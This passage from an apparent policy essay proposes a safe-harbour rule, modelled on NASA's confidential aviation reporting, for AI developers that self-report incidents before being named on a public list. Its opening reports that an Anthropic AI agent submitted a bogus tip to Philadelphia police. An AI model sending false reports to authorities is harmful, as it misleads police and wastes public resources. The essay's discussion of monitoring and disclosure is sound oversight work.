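### Protecting the company that disclosed

The Philadelphia police didn't know about a bogus tip from an Anthropic AI model until the company found the incident and told them. The department was angry and complained that it had heard nothing for months, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). The disclosures also led the White House to impose a reporting requirement on AI companies, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

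A listing would have further disadvantaged the developer for disclosing what it had found. A rival that had never searched its records would have had nothing to disclose and would have stayed off the list. Other developers would probably have concluded that it was better not to search their own records.

Aviation has a partial answer to this. American pilots who unintentionally break a rule can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence by reporting it to a confidential system that NASA runs. They have ten days from when they knew, or should have known, about the violation. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

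An AI list could adopt a similar rule. If a developer reported a danger that outsiders had not found, the organisers would publish the file, the corrective measures and the deadline, but would not list the developer. They would list it only if it missed the deadline or failed the outside check. If this rule had been in force, Anthropic could have avoided the 11 November listing by doing the same work.

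The words "should have known" matter because a developer with poor monitoring would have unlimited time if the period began only when it discovered a problem. Anthropic might have had trouble meeting this condition, since a company that runs agents on police websites could reasonably be expected to notice within weeks what the agents submit. The panel could still allow the protection in such a case but record the late discovery in the public file.

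Developers might abuse the rule by reporting trivial incidents for the credit, or by rushing out a report when they heard that a journalist was about to publish. The organisers could refuse protection for these rushed reports and in any case of grave harm. They would also have to accept that some careless developers would escape a listing, but without the rule they might never have heard about many of those cases.

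Protecting those who report problems does not make developers search for them. The list could treat failing to search as a dangerous practice in itself, and name any large developer that runs agents on the open internet without checking what the agents did there. Embedded evaluators could confirm that a developer had searched without publishing the records. A reporting duty like the White House's could also help, if it covers every major developer and someone checks the reports.

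The organisers should also publish how many transcripts each developer searched, because finding four models in 481 million transcripts is a very different result from finding four in a few thousand.
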